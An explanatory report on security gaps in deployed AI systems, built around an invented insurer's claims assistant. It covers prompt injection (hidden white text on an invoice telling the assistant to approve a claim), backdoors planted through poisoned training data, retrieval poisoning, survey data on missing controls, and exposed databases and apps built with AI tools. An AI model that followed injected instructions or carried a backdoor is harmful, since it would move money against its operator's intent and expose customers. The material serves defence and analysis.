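# Security and trust gaps in deployed AI: unprotected data and models, missing threat models, and weak detection and response

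## What has to be protected in a deployed AI system?

AI security is the part of computer security that deals with systems containing a trained model. It covers the model, the data it learned from, and the ordinary software through which people use it. An organisation usually connects its model to customers' messages and databases, and often to a payment system. Each connection gives outsiders something to read, change or misuse. Most of the protections such a system needs are decades old, and banks and hospitals already apply them to their other software. A few of the weaknesses are new and come from the way language models process text, and some of these have no dependable defence.

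Suppose an insurer runs a claims assistant built on a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. The assistant reads customers' emails, looks up their policy records, and can approve refunds of up to £100 without staff involvement. The insurer obtained a general-purpose model from a supplier and trained it further on its own old claims, a process called fine-tuning. Because the model can use tools (the record lookup and the refund function) as well as write replies, it counts as an AI agent.

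The assistant is invented, but insurers already run systems much like it. In Allianz's German pet insurance business, fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Software extracts the text of uploaded invoices, compares details such as the policy number with the policy data, and passes doubtful cases to staff. In Australia, Allianz uses seven AI agents to process small claims for food that spoiled in a power cut, but a person makes the payment decision, according to its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*. The invented insurer lets its assistant make payments and has it read free-form email from anyone.

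### The assets, stage by stage

The AI lifecycle runs from collecting data through training, packaging, deployment and operation to retirement. There is no agreed way to divide it into stages. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the US research organisation RAND, uses four. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) uses 32, because it starts a new stage wherever there is a change in who can access what. Six stages are enough for the claims assistant.

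After collection, the insurer has ten years of claims emails to use as training data, each with the decision a member of staff made. The emails are sensitive, and an attacker can also use them to tamper with the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an attacker who controls a fairly small share of the training examples can plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes the model behave as the attacker chooses. At the insurer, the attacker might insert a batch of doctored claims that all contain the same odd phrase and are all marked as approved.

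Training produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The insurer's weights came from the supplier, which matters because Vassilev and colleagues report that researchers have found backdoors that survive both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Packaging then bundles the weights with the software that will load them. A supplier can sign the package by attaching a cryptographic seal that no longer matches if anyone changes the file. Batzolis and colleagues note that many models circulate without such a check.

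Deployment adds most of the other assets that need protection. The system prompt is the standing text that the insurer's developers place before every customer's email, and it includes the refund rules. The retrieval store holds policy wordings and staff guidance, which the software searches for passages to add to the model's input alongside each email. Keys are secret strings that the assistant uses to identify itself to the policy database and the payment system, and tool permissions set out what it may do once connected. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which one crafted document in a retrieval store was enough to steer a model's answers.

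Once in operation, the assistant accumulates conversation logs, which serve as evidence when something goes wrong. These logs often become training data too, so a manipulated conversation can affect the next version of the model. Batzolis and colleagues list what can remain exposed after a model is retired: old weights from which someone might still extract private data, keys that nobody revoked, and the model's name, which an adversary can claim for their own model.

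| Asset | If an outsider reads it | If someone alters or misuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customers' addresses, vet bills and bank details leak | The next model learns to approve claims it should refuse |
| Model weights | A thief has a working copy and can rehearse fraudulent claims on it until one passes | Decisions change while the surrounding software looks the same |
| System prompt | Fraudsters learn the refund limit and the checks behind it | Every customer's claim falls under somebody else's rules |
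| Retrieval store | Internal guidance on disputed claims becomes public | The assistant quotes false policy terms to customers |
| Conversation logs | Recent correspondence leaks, often with attachments | Investigators lose the record of what happened |
| Keys | The reader can go straight to the policy database, with no need of the assistant | An intruder acts under the assistant's name |
| Tool permissions | An attacker learns which actions are worth attempting | Refunds go to people with no claim to them |

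RAND groups the protections for an AI system into fifteen families, from identity checks to incident response, and applies eleven of them at all four stages of the system. The insurer's case shows why so many are repeated. The same vet bill may be in the training data, a log and a backup, and restricting access to the live assistant protects none of those copies.

### Why one protection cannot stand in for another

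Security specialists usually divide what they are defending into confidentiality, integrity and availability. *CIA Triad*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), gives the standard definitions. Confidentiality means upholding the authorised limits on who may see information, integrity means guarding it against improper change or destruction, and availability means that people can reach and use it promptly and reliably. A leaked vet bill is a loss of confidentiality, and a refund limit that someone has tampered with is a loss of integrity. If the assistant hangs on the Monday after a storm, that is a loss of availability. An attacker can cause this with an email whose hidden text sets the model a long, pointless task.

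For systems that generate text, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse to the list of attackers' goals, meaning getting around the owner's restrictions on what the system will produce. For example, an insurer would want to stop a stranger from using its claims assistant to write convincing scam letters, even if the stranger leaked nothing, altered no records and didn't block anyone from using the system.

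Four kinds of protection come up repeatedly. Access control means that the system itself enforces rules about who or what may read, change or use something. Encryption scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it. It can apply at rest (on a disk), in transit (over a network) or in use (during computation). A threat model is a written account of what a system must protect, who might attack it and how, and what stops them. Much of it concerns trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one, such as where a stranger's email enters the model's input. Detection and response means recording what a system does, recognising attacks or failures in the record, and acting to contain them.

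NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) treats protecting, detecting and responding as separate functions. A series of mishaps at the insurer shows why separating them makes sense.

Suppose a contractor steals an insurer's backup disk. The access rules on the policy database don't protect the data, because the contractor can bypass the database and read the disk directly. If the insurer encrypted the disk and kept the key elsewhere, the contractor can't make sense of the data. Now suppose an employee in the motor department looks up a neighbour's health claims on the ordinary staff screen. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the system decrypts records for every user the rules admit. Only a narrower access rule would have kept the employee out.

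Access control and encryption don't stop an outsider's email from steering the assistant into an undeserved £90 refund. The assistant holds a valid key, the rules permit it to approve refunds, and the data travelled over an encrypted connection. Someone could have written a threat model before launch, considering what a dishonest customer might write and deciding, for example, that refunds may go only to the account that pays the premium. Engineers would still have had to build the controls it called for before it could prevent anything.

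It will also miss things. If 300 such emails arrive over a weekend, each one under the limit, no single refund looks wrong. Somebody has to watch the log to see the pattern, and somebody needs the authority to switch off the refund function. The insurer could not rely on monitoring alone, because an alarm reporting that a million policy records have left its systems comes too late to prevent the loss.

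### What ordinary software does not share

All of that would hold for a claims system with no AI in it. Two properties of language models complicate the picture.

A language model receives instructions and data in the same text. The insurer's software joins the system prompt, the retrieved passages and the customer's email into one string, and the model continues it. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in the model's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. A customer could use white type on a white invoice to tell the assistant to approve the claim.

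In SQL injection, a similar problem in older software, an attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately, so the database never treats the surname as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because they only process a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Developers can make attacks harder by marking untrusted text or training the model to prioritise the operator's instructions, but in his view these measures add a distinction between instructions and data that the technology itself does not make.

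The other property is that nobody can fully read a model's behaviour from its code. In a conventional refund program, a reviewer can find the line that compares the amount with the limit. The assistant's code loads the weights and passes text through them, so whatever decides a claim is somewhere in the weights. Vassilev and colleagues warn that organisations may be unable to audit weights for planted weaknesses as they often can with open-source software. They also cite theoretical work on backdoors that no inspection could find, but leave open whether such backdoors could be made practical. Reviewers miss faults in ordinary programs too, so the difference is partly one of degree.

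Still, it leaves the insurer relying on tests, which cover only the inputs somebody thought to try and only the version tested. Batzolis and colleagues point to models that look harmless at full precision but behave differently after quantisation, a routine compression of the weights that saves memory. An insurer that tested the full-precision model and then deployed the compressed one would have missed this change.

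### Gaps, unsolved problems and trust

A gap is a known protection that is missing. The insurer's unencrypted logs are a gap, and so is a policy database that anyone who finds its address can query. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) describes another example, the ShadowRay attacks, in which intruders seized other organisations' computing power because access controls, a long-established protection, were too weak.

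An unsolved problem is an attack that even a diligent defender cannot reliably stop. Prompt injection is the clearest case. SQL injection, by contrast, has a defence that works. By David C's account, SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL databases and few had dealt with the risk. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have an equivalent defence.

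Blurring the distinction between ordinary security failures and unsolved AI problems helps people on both sides of an argument. A vendor can excuse an unprotected database as an unsolved AI problem, and a critic can fault an insurer for not applying a fix that doesn't exist.

In practice a single incident often involves both. Nobody can guarantee that the assistant will ignore a hidden instruction, but the insurer let a model that reads strangers' email move money. David C relays a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model is processing text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger cannot approve refunds, so a model with a stranger's email in its input should not be able to either.

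Applied strictly, the rule would remove the £100 refund function, which was presumably a major reason for buying the assistant. Under a looser arrangement, the assistant would propose a refund, and conventional software that takes no instructions from the email would check the amount, the policy and the destination account before paying. Vassilev and colleagues likewise suggest that designers build systems on the assumption that injection will sometimes succeed. If the insurer has no such limit, it has a security gap, even though injection itself is an unsolved problem.

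Signing a model is a well-understood technique, but Batzolis and colleagues observe that no standard for it has been widely adopted. It is debatable how available a protection must be before anyone can be faulted for not using it. A signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't show that the model is safe, because a supplier can unknowingly sign a poisoned one.

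The insurer therefore relies on its supplier, much as customers rely on the insurer. For security purposes, trust means relying on protections that one cannot inspect, whether or not one feels confident in them. A customer with a sick dog and a large bill may send the invoice to the assistant even if they thoroughly distrust it.

The insurer's position is not much better. Real insurers depend on outside developers in the same way. Allianz, for example, announced a partnership with the AI company Anthropic in January 2026. Batzolis and colleagues find that whoever deploys a model typically cannot see the decisions that went into making it, yet has to answer for how it behaves in use. They sorted the provisions of the EU's AI Act and two widely used standards by lifecycle stage. All 22 provisions that apply from the model's release onward concerned producing evidence, such as documentation,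 logs and incident reports. Of the eleven that apply earlier, to data and training, ten concerned the choices developers make, but the researchers found no outside check on whether developers had made those choices well.

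## How common are missing encryption, access controls and oversight?

Outsiders rarely inspect how companies protect their AI systems, so most figures on missing protections come from surveys of the companies themselves. Researchers can also scan the internet for exposed machines, but a scan won't reveal an unencrypted backup disk or a missing policy. Surveys can cover both, but the answers depend on what respondents know and are willing to admit. Many of the surveys also come from companies that sell security products.

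### What breached organisations reported

The most detailed figures come from an annual study of data breaches, events that put personal or confidential records at risk. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carries out the study, and IBM sponsors, analyses and publishes it. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations around the world that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026).

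In IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), about one in five respondents reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls on their AI. Only 40% of all respondents used access controls on AI models and data. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of the full study, reports that 53% had not encrypted sensitive data at rest and in transit when the breach happened, and another 10% didn't know whether they had.

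To measure oversight, Ponemon asked about AI governance policies, which are an organisation's rules for managing its AI and for finding shadow AI, the AI tools that employees use without its approval or knowledge. It found that 68% of organisations had no finished policy (35% had none and 33% were still developing one). Strict approval before an AI system goes live was the most common governance control, at 38%. Security incidents involving shadow AI had affected 43% of organisations. At the insurer, such an incident might involve a claims handler who pastes a customer's vet bills into a public chatbot to get a summary.

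A non-human identity is an account, key or token used by software, such as the key that lets the claims assistant into the payment system. Only 46% of the organisations secured such identities in their AI workflows, and just 36% of that group monitored how the identities behaved, according to a law firm's summary, Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). About one in six of the full sample therefore did both.

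Known methods could fix most of these failings, and the reported causes of AI breaches are consistent with this. The two most common causes, at 27% each, were badly configured cloud services and compromised applications, plug-ins or APIs (interfaces that let programs call one another). The most expensive incidents were attacks on the model itself. IBM puts the average loss at $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data from a model's answers, and at $5.89 million for prompt injection.

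### What changed between 2025 and 2026

The previous edition, IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025), was the first in the series to cover AI security. It used data from 600 organisations that had breaches between March 2024 and February 2025.

| Finding | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of an AI model or application | 13% | 21% |
| Of those, lacked proper AI access controls | 97% | 92% |
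| No AI governance policy at all | 41% | 35% |
| AI governance policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
| Strict approval before AI deployment | 45% | 38% |
| Regular audits for unsanctioned AI | 34% | 29% |
| Security incident involving shadow AI | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |

Ponemon recruits a different sample each year, so the table doesn't track changes at individual companies. The samples aren't random either, and IBM cautions that margins of error cannot be applied to the results. Even with random samples of this size, the rise in organisations without a finished policy, from 63% to 68%, would not be statistically significant at the 95% level, although the rises in AI breaches and shadow AI incidents would be.

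Among organisations that had an AI breach, the share without proper access controls fell from 97% in 2025 to 92% in 2026, but the change reflects only a handful of companies. Roughly two of about 78 breached organisations had proper controls in 2025, compared with about ten of 126 in 2026.

The 45% approval figure for 2025 covered only organisations that already had a governance policy, so it represents about one in six of the full sample. *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), an article on the new edition in the trade magazine Security Management, presents the 38% as a share of organisations generally. If the 38% has the same narrow base as the 2025 figure, only about one organisation in eight had strict approval.

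The largest change is in shadow AI. Cybersecurity Dive (2026), a trade publication, describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, but in 2025 Ponemon asked whether the organisation had experienced such an incident, so the figure is better read as a share of organisations. Some of the increase may come from companies recognising incidents they would once have missed (11% of the 2025 sample were unsure whether they had had one). Because so few organisations audit for unsanctioned tools, others have presumably had incidents they still haven't noticed.

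### Do missing access controls lead to breaches?

In a hypothetical sample of 1,000 organisations based on IBM's rounded figures, 20% had an AI breach, 92% of those lacked access controls, and 60% of the whole sample lacked them.

- Of the 200 organisations with an AI breach, 184 lacked controls and 16 had them.
- Of all 1,000 organisations, 600 lacked controls and 400 had them.
- The breach rate without controls is therefore 184 ÷ 600, or about 31%.
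- The breach rate with controls is 16 ÷ 400, or 4%.

On these numbers, organisations without access controls had AI breaches nearly eight times as often as the rest. That would be a surprisingly large difference for such a basic measure, and there are several reasons not to believe it.

The 92% and 60% figures differ mainly in what they measure. The 92% lacked *proper* controls, which according to Emerging Europe include role-based access (permissions that depend on a person's job) and multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity in addition to a password). The 60% did not report using any access controls on AI models and data. A company that protects its model with one shared password could count as having access controls under the broader measure but lacking proper ones under the stricter measure.

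The result depends heavily on the share of the whole sample that lacked proper controls. If that share were 85%, the breach rates would be 184 ÷ 850 and 16 ÷ 150, or about 22% and 11%, a twofold difference instead of an eightfold one. If the share were 92%, both rates would be 20%, and the figures would show no link between controls and AI breaches.

IBM itself has not always distinguished inadequate controls from absent ones. It described the 97% as lacking proper AI access controls in its 2025 report, but as having no AI access controls in place in its press release (IBM, 2025).

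Another problem is that every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach of some kind. The 31% is the share of breached companies without AI access controls whose breach involved their AI, not the chance that a company without those controls will have its AI attacked. A company whose controls kept every intruder out would not have been in the study. There may also be an error in the opposite direction. A breached company that runs no AI would probably report having no access controls on AI, and because it could not have had an AI breach, it would lower the 31%.

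Respondents also answered after the breach. When an attacker has broken into a model, investigators look for the weakness that allowed it, and almost any intrusion will look like a failure of access control in hindsight. A company whose breach began with a stolen laptop has less reason to check the permissions on its AI and may assume they are fine.

How access controls work is still a good reason to use them, but IBM's figures don't show how much the controls lower the breach rate.

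### Which data did organisations leave unencrypted?

The 53% figure covers sensitive data in general, including payroll records and customer lists, and isn't broken down for training data, conversation logs or model weights. An organisation could encrypt its customer database but not its AI logs, or the other way round.

The question also sets a fairly high bar. IBM reports that 37% of organisations encrypt sensitive data both at rest and in transit; the rest are the 53% and the 10% who didn't know. An organisation that encrypts its disks but not the traffic between its servers presumably falls within the 53%. Cybersecurity Dive therefore overstates the finding when it writes that most victims failed to encrypt their data.

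The cloud security vendor Orca Security found that between 87% and 98% of AI workloads on the three major cloud providers lack customer-managed encryption, in which the customer controls the keys, according to a summary from the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body. The cloud provider may still encrypt the data with its own keys, so Orca's range doesn't measure how much AI data is unencrypted.

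### Other vendors' surveys

Accenture, a consulting firm that sells security services, surveyed 2,286 security and technology executives online between the end of October and December 2024 for *Only One in 10 Organizations Globally Are Ready* (June 2025). All worked for organisations with revenues above $1 billion. Accenture concluded that 77% of the organisations lacked essential data and AI security practices. Only 22% had clear policies and training for using generative AI, and 25% fully used encryption and access controls to protect sensitive information.

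Because the measure is "full use", a company that encrypts nine of its ten databases could belong to the other 75%, along with a company that encrypts none. Accenture's headline claim that 90% of organisations are not adequately prepared has a similar weakness. It covers everyone outside the top category, including the 27% that Accenture places in a middle group called the "Progressing Zone".

HiddenLayer (2026), a company that sells AI security software, surveyed 250 IT and security leaders and reported a more positive view of basic protections. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026), the web page for the same report, describes encryption, governance and secure deployment as becoming common. It finds weaknesses in runtime visibility (seeing what a model does in live use), adversarial testing (attacking one's own system to find its faults) and plans for responding to AI incidents.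 The page credits the research to more than 500 security professionals, and it is unclear why the press release gives the number as 250.

HiddenLayer and IBM agree about shadow AI. In HiddenLayer's survey, 76% called it a definite or probable problem, up from 61% a year earlier. Their findings on governance are harder to reconcile. HiddenLayer reports that governance is spreading, but the share of IBM's sample with a finished AI policy was 37% in 2025 and 32% in 2026. Adversarial testing, which HiddenLayer identifies as a weak spot, was the only one of six governance controls that Emerging Europe found to be more common in IBM's 2026 sample than in the previous one. Only 25% of the 2026 sample had it.

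The respondents and questions differ, which may explain much of this. But each company also found serious gaps in the areas where it sells products. IBM sells identity, encryption and security automation products, while HiddenLayer sells runtime monitoring and simulated attacks. Emerging Europe says this overlap does not make IBM's data wrong, which seems fair, and the same applies to HiddenLayer. Vendors naturally ask about the problems they work on, but they also decide what counts as adequate protection, and terms like "proper", "essential" and "fully" give them wide discretion.

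The surveys also have limits unrelated to commercial interest. Ponemon did not test whether the organisations that declined to take part differed from those that agreed. Its researchers believe the sample leans towards organisations with more mature privacy or security programmes, so the real gaps could be wider than reported. Respondents may also not know the answers. In HiddenLayer's survey, 31% of organisations could not tell whether they had suffered an AI breach in the past year. In the same survey, 53% of respondents admitted to having withheld a breach report for fear of a backlash, and they may not have been fully open in their survey answers either.

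### A government survey

The UK government, which sells no security products, first asked about AI in the latest edition of its annual survey. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office commissioned the research company Ipsos to conduct the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covered a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Ipsos weighted the answers to represent all UK businesses except sole traders and firms with no online presence. Unlike IBM's sample, this one includes businesses that had no breach.

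DSIT found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools and another 10% were adopting or actively considering them. Of these two groups combined, 24% had security practices or processes for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce them within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

The 24% may understate how many businesses already using AI have security practices for it, because the figure also covers businesses that are only considering AI and have little to secure yet. The 24% comes to about 7% of all businesses. Even if all of those were already using AI, they would make up only about 35% of the businesses that do. So at least about 65% of businesses using AI did not report any security practices for it, which supports the vendors' broad claim without relying on their samples.

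Some of those businesses may protect their AI tools with general security controls. Across all businesses, 73% restrict administrator rights to specific users and 47% require some form of two-factor authentication. Among large businesses (250 or more employees), the figures are 96% and 90%. These controls could well cover an AI service that staff reach through the company's usual login, but not a chatbot account that an employee opened privately.

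DSIT reports much less unprotected data than IBM does. Only 14% of businesses told DSIT they held personal data without protection such as anonymisation or encryption, and 77% said they protected it. The tests differed, however, because a business could meet DSIT's with anonymisation alone, whereas IBM's 37% had to encrypt sensitive data in two states. DSIT's figure may also be too optimistic, because in follow-up interviews a few organisations assumed their data was encrypted without being certain, particularly when it was in a supplier's system.

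Estimates of cost differ even more. IBM puts the global average cost of a breach at $4.99 million. Security Management misreports the average as $6 million and gives $4.99 million as the previous year's figure. The $6 million is IBM's average for breaches in which the attackers used AI, for example to impersonate someone with a deepfake, and the previous year's overall average was $4.44 million.

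In DSIT's survey, by contrast, the median cost that businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. DSIT counts every attack that a business noticed, including phishing emails that did no harm, while IBM's 2026 study covers only breaches that compromised between 2,590 and 115,380 records. A median also doesn't reflect how expensive the rare, very costly breaches are, while an average does. More than half of the businesses that DSIT surveyed had fewer than ten employees, and an insurer with ten years of claims emails on its servers is more like the organisations in IBM's study.

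## How does the data held by AI services end up open to strangers?

Besides surveying companies, researchers can look for exposed data by requesting it from servers, and in 2025 and 2026 they found a lot this way. In most cases, the server sent the data to anyone who requested it, so nobody had to break in. Some belonged to AI services that store users' conversations. Much of the rest belonged to ordinary apps that people had built with AI tools, often without being able to read the code.

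### Open buckets and open databases

A storage bucket is a cloud folder in which every file has its own web address. AI services need a lot of this storage because users upload documents for the model to read and expect to see them again in their browser. A service can show a file securely by checking who the user is and then issuing a link that expires after a few minutes. It is quicker to make the whole bucket public, but then every link works for everyone and never expires.

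How much a stranger can then take depends on whether they can list the files in the bucket. On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, an owner can let anonymous visitors read only the files whose addresses they already know, or let them list everything in the bucket as well. A stranger who can list the files can download them all with a short script, while one who can't has to guess the addresses or find them in forwarded links.

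In October 2026 it emerged that 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to AI models from many companies, had left its users' files open. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 17.6 million files included private AI chats and business documents. *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* (Fadilpašić, 2026) gives a slightly higher count and describes an unprotected database. With so many files in a cloud store, a storage bucket seems more likely, and news reports often use "database" for both.

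Only request logs could show whether strangers downloaded the 302.ai files, but cloud storage services commonly leave detailed request logging off by default.

A database can become public in much the same way. It normally accepts requests only from the company's own servers, and only with a password. But a developer might open it to the internet to run a test from home, or install it with a default account that has no password, and forget to fix the setting afterward. Automated scanners constantly try addresses across the internet, so somebody will probably find it. Anyone who connects can list and read the tables, and often change or delete records.

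DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, left a database open to the internet in January 2025, just as its chatbot was becoming popular around the world. Researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found it within minutes and could run commands on it from an ordinary web browser without logging in. One command listed the database's tables, one of which held more than a million log entries, including users' chat messages in plain text, secret keys and details of DeepSeek's internal systems. Wiz reported that an intruder could have taken full control of the database. DeepSeek closed it soon after Wiz contacted the company. Encrypting the disk would not have protected the data, because the database itself accepted requests from anyone.

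### When the browser queries the database directly

The third route is harder to spot because the database is meant to be reachable from the internet. In a conventional web application, the visitor's browser sends requests to the company's server, and only the server connects to the database. The server holds the password, and its code selects which records to send back. Supabase, a company that hosts databases, lets the browser query the database directly, so the developer doesn't have to write a server program. AI app builders use this arrangement heavily.

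A claims handler at the insurer might ask an AI builder for a page where customers can follow their claims. The builder would create a table called "claims" and write code that runs in each customer's browser. Sample code in Supabase's *The Postgres Development Platform* shows the usual pattern. It connects with the project's address and a public key, then requests every column of every row in a table of to-do items. Equivalent code on the insurer's page would request every claim.

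Whether that is dangerous depends on what the database does with the request:

1. The customer's browser downloads the page, including the project's address and the public key. Anyone can read both in the page's source code.
2. The customer logs in and receives a signed token, a piece of data containing their user ID that they cannot forge.
3. The browser requests all the claims and sends the key and the token along with the request.
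4. The database checks whether this kind of visitor, anonymous or logged in, may use the "claims" table at all.
5. If row-level security is on, the database tests each record against its rules and returns only those that pass.

Row-level security is a set of database rules that decide which users may read or change each record. The security firm DeepStrike (2025) gives a typical rule that lets a user read only the rows where `user_id = auth.uid()`. The rule compares the customer number stored with the claim to the user ID from the login token. A stranger who copies the public key has no token, so the user ID is empty and no claim matches.

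| Who sends the request | Customers may read their own claims | No row-level rules | Any logged-in user may read claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger with only the public key | Nothing | Every claim | Nothing, until they open an account |
| Customer with two claims | Those two claims | Every claim | Every claim |

The public key is the same in all three columns. It tells Supabase which project the request is for and doesn't identify a person, so publishing it does no harm if the rules are right. If the table is open to anonymous visitors and has no rules, the key is all a stranger needs. Hiding it wouldn't work, since every visitor's browser has to have it. (Supabase also issues a secret key that bypasses the rules entirely, and that one must never appear in a page.)

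A rule can also be so broad that it exposes private columns along with public ones, which is easy to miss. Many apps let everyone read the table of user profiles so that names and pictures appear on the page. *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026), from the security vendor Abbi Labs, points out that row-level security controls which rows a visitor can read but not which columns. The page may request only usernames, but a visitor can edit the request to ask for every column and receive email addresses and phone numbers too. Moving the private columns into a separate table with a stricter rule fixes this.

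The owner is unlikely to notice any of this. The claims handler logs in, sees the right two claims and concludes that the page works, but the browser code may only be hiding the other customers' claims. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, explains that an AI agent can get an app to this stage without setting up restrictions for each kind of user. Supabase turns on row-level security for tables that people create in its control panel, but agents often create tables with scripts, which can bypass that safeguard.

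### How many apps have this problem?

The largest study of a single AI app builder came out in November 2026. Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg, worked with the German newspaper Handelsblatt to examine apps made with Lovable, a tool that turns a written description into a working web app (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). The researchers found 159,041 Lovable projects in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and examined the 34,545 that kept their data in Supabase. As soon as the page loaded, 24,664 of these sent database records to a visitor who had not logged in.

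That is 71% of the Supabase projects, but apps are often meant to send records to strangers, as when a restaurant's page shows its menu. The 7,403 projects whose records contained email addresses are more worrying. They make up 30% of the 24,664 and 21% of all the projects examined. The researchers found more than 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages from one forum, over 1,000 records with passport numbers, and 280,000 emails that a company had sent to its customers.

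Crissy Field warns against reading the 30% as a leak rate, because some of the addresses are public contact details or test data. The projects in Common Crawl are also not representative of all Lovable apps. The firm sells security reviews, so it gains from a worrying result. However, its researchers did not download whole databases, so the affected collections may be larger than the records they saw.

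Crissy Field describes recurring access-control errors in the apps' database connections but withholds the details to avoid giving thieves instructions. Cornelißen attributes the errors to a well-known pattern of missing or overly broad row-level rules. This is the most likely explanation, though the published findings don't show how many apps had no rules and how many had overly broad ones. Lovable calls the problem industry-wide and, in its documentation, makes users responsible for securing their apps.

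Other studies support Lovable on that point. In September 2026 the security company UpGuard collected about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase and used each site's public key to request a table called "users". If there was no such table, the error message sometimes included the name of another one. According to Antipov, UpGuard found 16,326 databases with readable tables. More than half of them, 9,104 according to Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps*, appeared to hold personal data.

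UpGuard mostly judged this from table and column names, without reading the contents. It looked more closely at a few databases and found real people's records. A service for makers of adult content exposed more than 100,000 private messages and the details of 65,467 users, including information from identity documents. A service for people moving to Canada had stored 884 customer passwords in plain text.

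Smaller scans give very different rates. Cornelißen recounts that Christopher Helm checked 670 German websites in May 2026 and found almost half of their Supabase databases open. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* reports only 39 sites, or under 4%, with tables that anyone with the public key could read in full. "Vibe coding" means having an AI write software and accepting the result largely unread. The paper also reports 172 sites where anyone could delete records. That count may be too high, because it would be odd for so many owners to block reading but allow deletion. Supabase can report success for a deletion that matched no records, so a scanner that relied on this response would overcount.

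### Apps that start out public

Database rules don't matter much if the app shows its contents to every visitor. In two other studies from 2026, the main cause of the exposure was a sharing setting that was public by default.

The Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other assets that people had made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, according to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026). About 5,000 contained sensitive corporate data. The exposed data included a hospital's summaries of conversations between doctors and patients, and conversations with patients at a long-term care facility for children. Some of the tools made apps public unless the user changed the setting, and search engines had indexed many of the apps.

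Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, objected that public apps are expected to be reachable on the internet. A spokesperson for Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and that Red Access had withheld the addresses the company needed to investigate. These objections are fair for the 380,000 figure, since most public apps are public for good reason. They don't refute the 5,000 figure, although that count is Red Access's own. Axios independently confirmed several exposures, including internal financial information from a Brazilian bank.

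The Grok case shows more clearly how a default works. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, added an app builder to its Grok chatbot in late July 2026. By November, the security firm Claroc had found 43,601 web addresses for Grok apps, more than 400 for each day since the launch. Of the 37,571 apps still online, 35,578 (94.7%) opened without a login, according to Popular AI's *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (2026).

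A Grok app stays private until its creator publishes it. The creator then chooses between "Anyone with the link", "Invited users" and "Only you". *Grok Build* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Grok selected "Anyone with the link" by default in the paid account that Claroc tested. In the same comparison, ChatGPT's equivalent setting defaulted to "Only me".

Strangers can find Grok apps shared with "anyone with the link" without being given the link. Each app has its own hostname, the first part of its web address, and browsers look up hostnames in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. Some companies collect records of these lookups and let customers search them. Once someone has opened an app, its hostname can appear in these records, and Claroc found the apps by searching them. The part of an address after the hostname never goes through DNS, so a random code placed there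 would at least not leak this way.

The AI service Muse had the same flaw in its shared pages. In October 2026, David Singleton announced that Muse had disabled sharing immediately after a researcher published the problem. SpaceXSI, by contrast, took down 24 open apps that its own staff and staff at its sister company X had built, but two days after Claroc published, there was still no sign that it had changed the default for everyone or secured the other apps.

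SpaceXSI replied that publishing takes several steps and that its employees' accounts start at "Only you". Claroc answered that extra steps protect nobody if the last screen already has "Anyone with the link" selected. Claroc's argument is stronger for ordinary users. The 24 exposed staff apps are harder to explain. The employees may have changed the setting or used personal accounts, or the safer default may have arrived after they published. If they changed the setting themselves, a safe default would not have prevented those exposures.

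The 94.7% is probably also higher than the rate for all Grok apps, because an app that many people visit is more likely to leave a trace in DNS records than one that only its creator opens. Most of the open apps were harmless games, calculators and landing pages. Claroc estimated that about one in ten held internal or personal information and that 650 to 800 held private data. One app listed more than 3,500 hospital employees, and another contained a clinical briefing on a patient in intensive care.

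Changing the sharing setting would not have fixed every app. Claroc had Grok build a customer list app with a Google login for a fictional four-person sales team. The app added anyone who signed in with a Google account to the team before checking whether they were a member, so any stranger could read, edit and delete the customers' records. The login established who visitors were (authentication) but not what they were allowed to do (authorisation). A claims handler testing such an app could miss the flaw because the login screen would appear to work.

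The four large studies look less far apart once the harmless apps are set aside:

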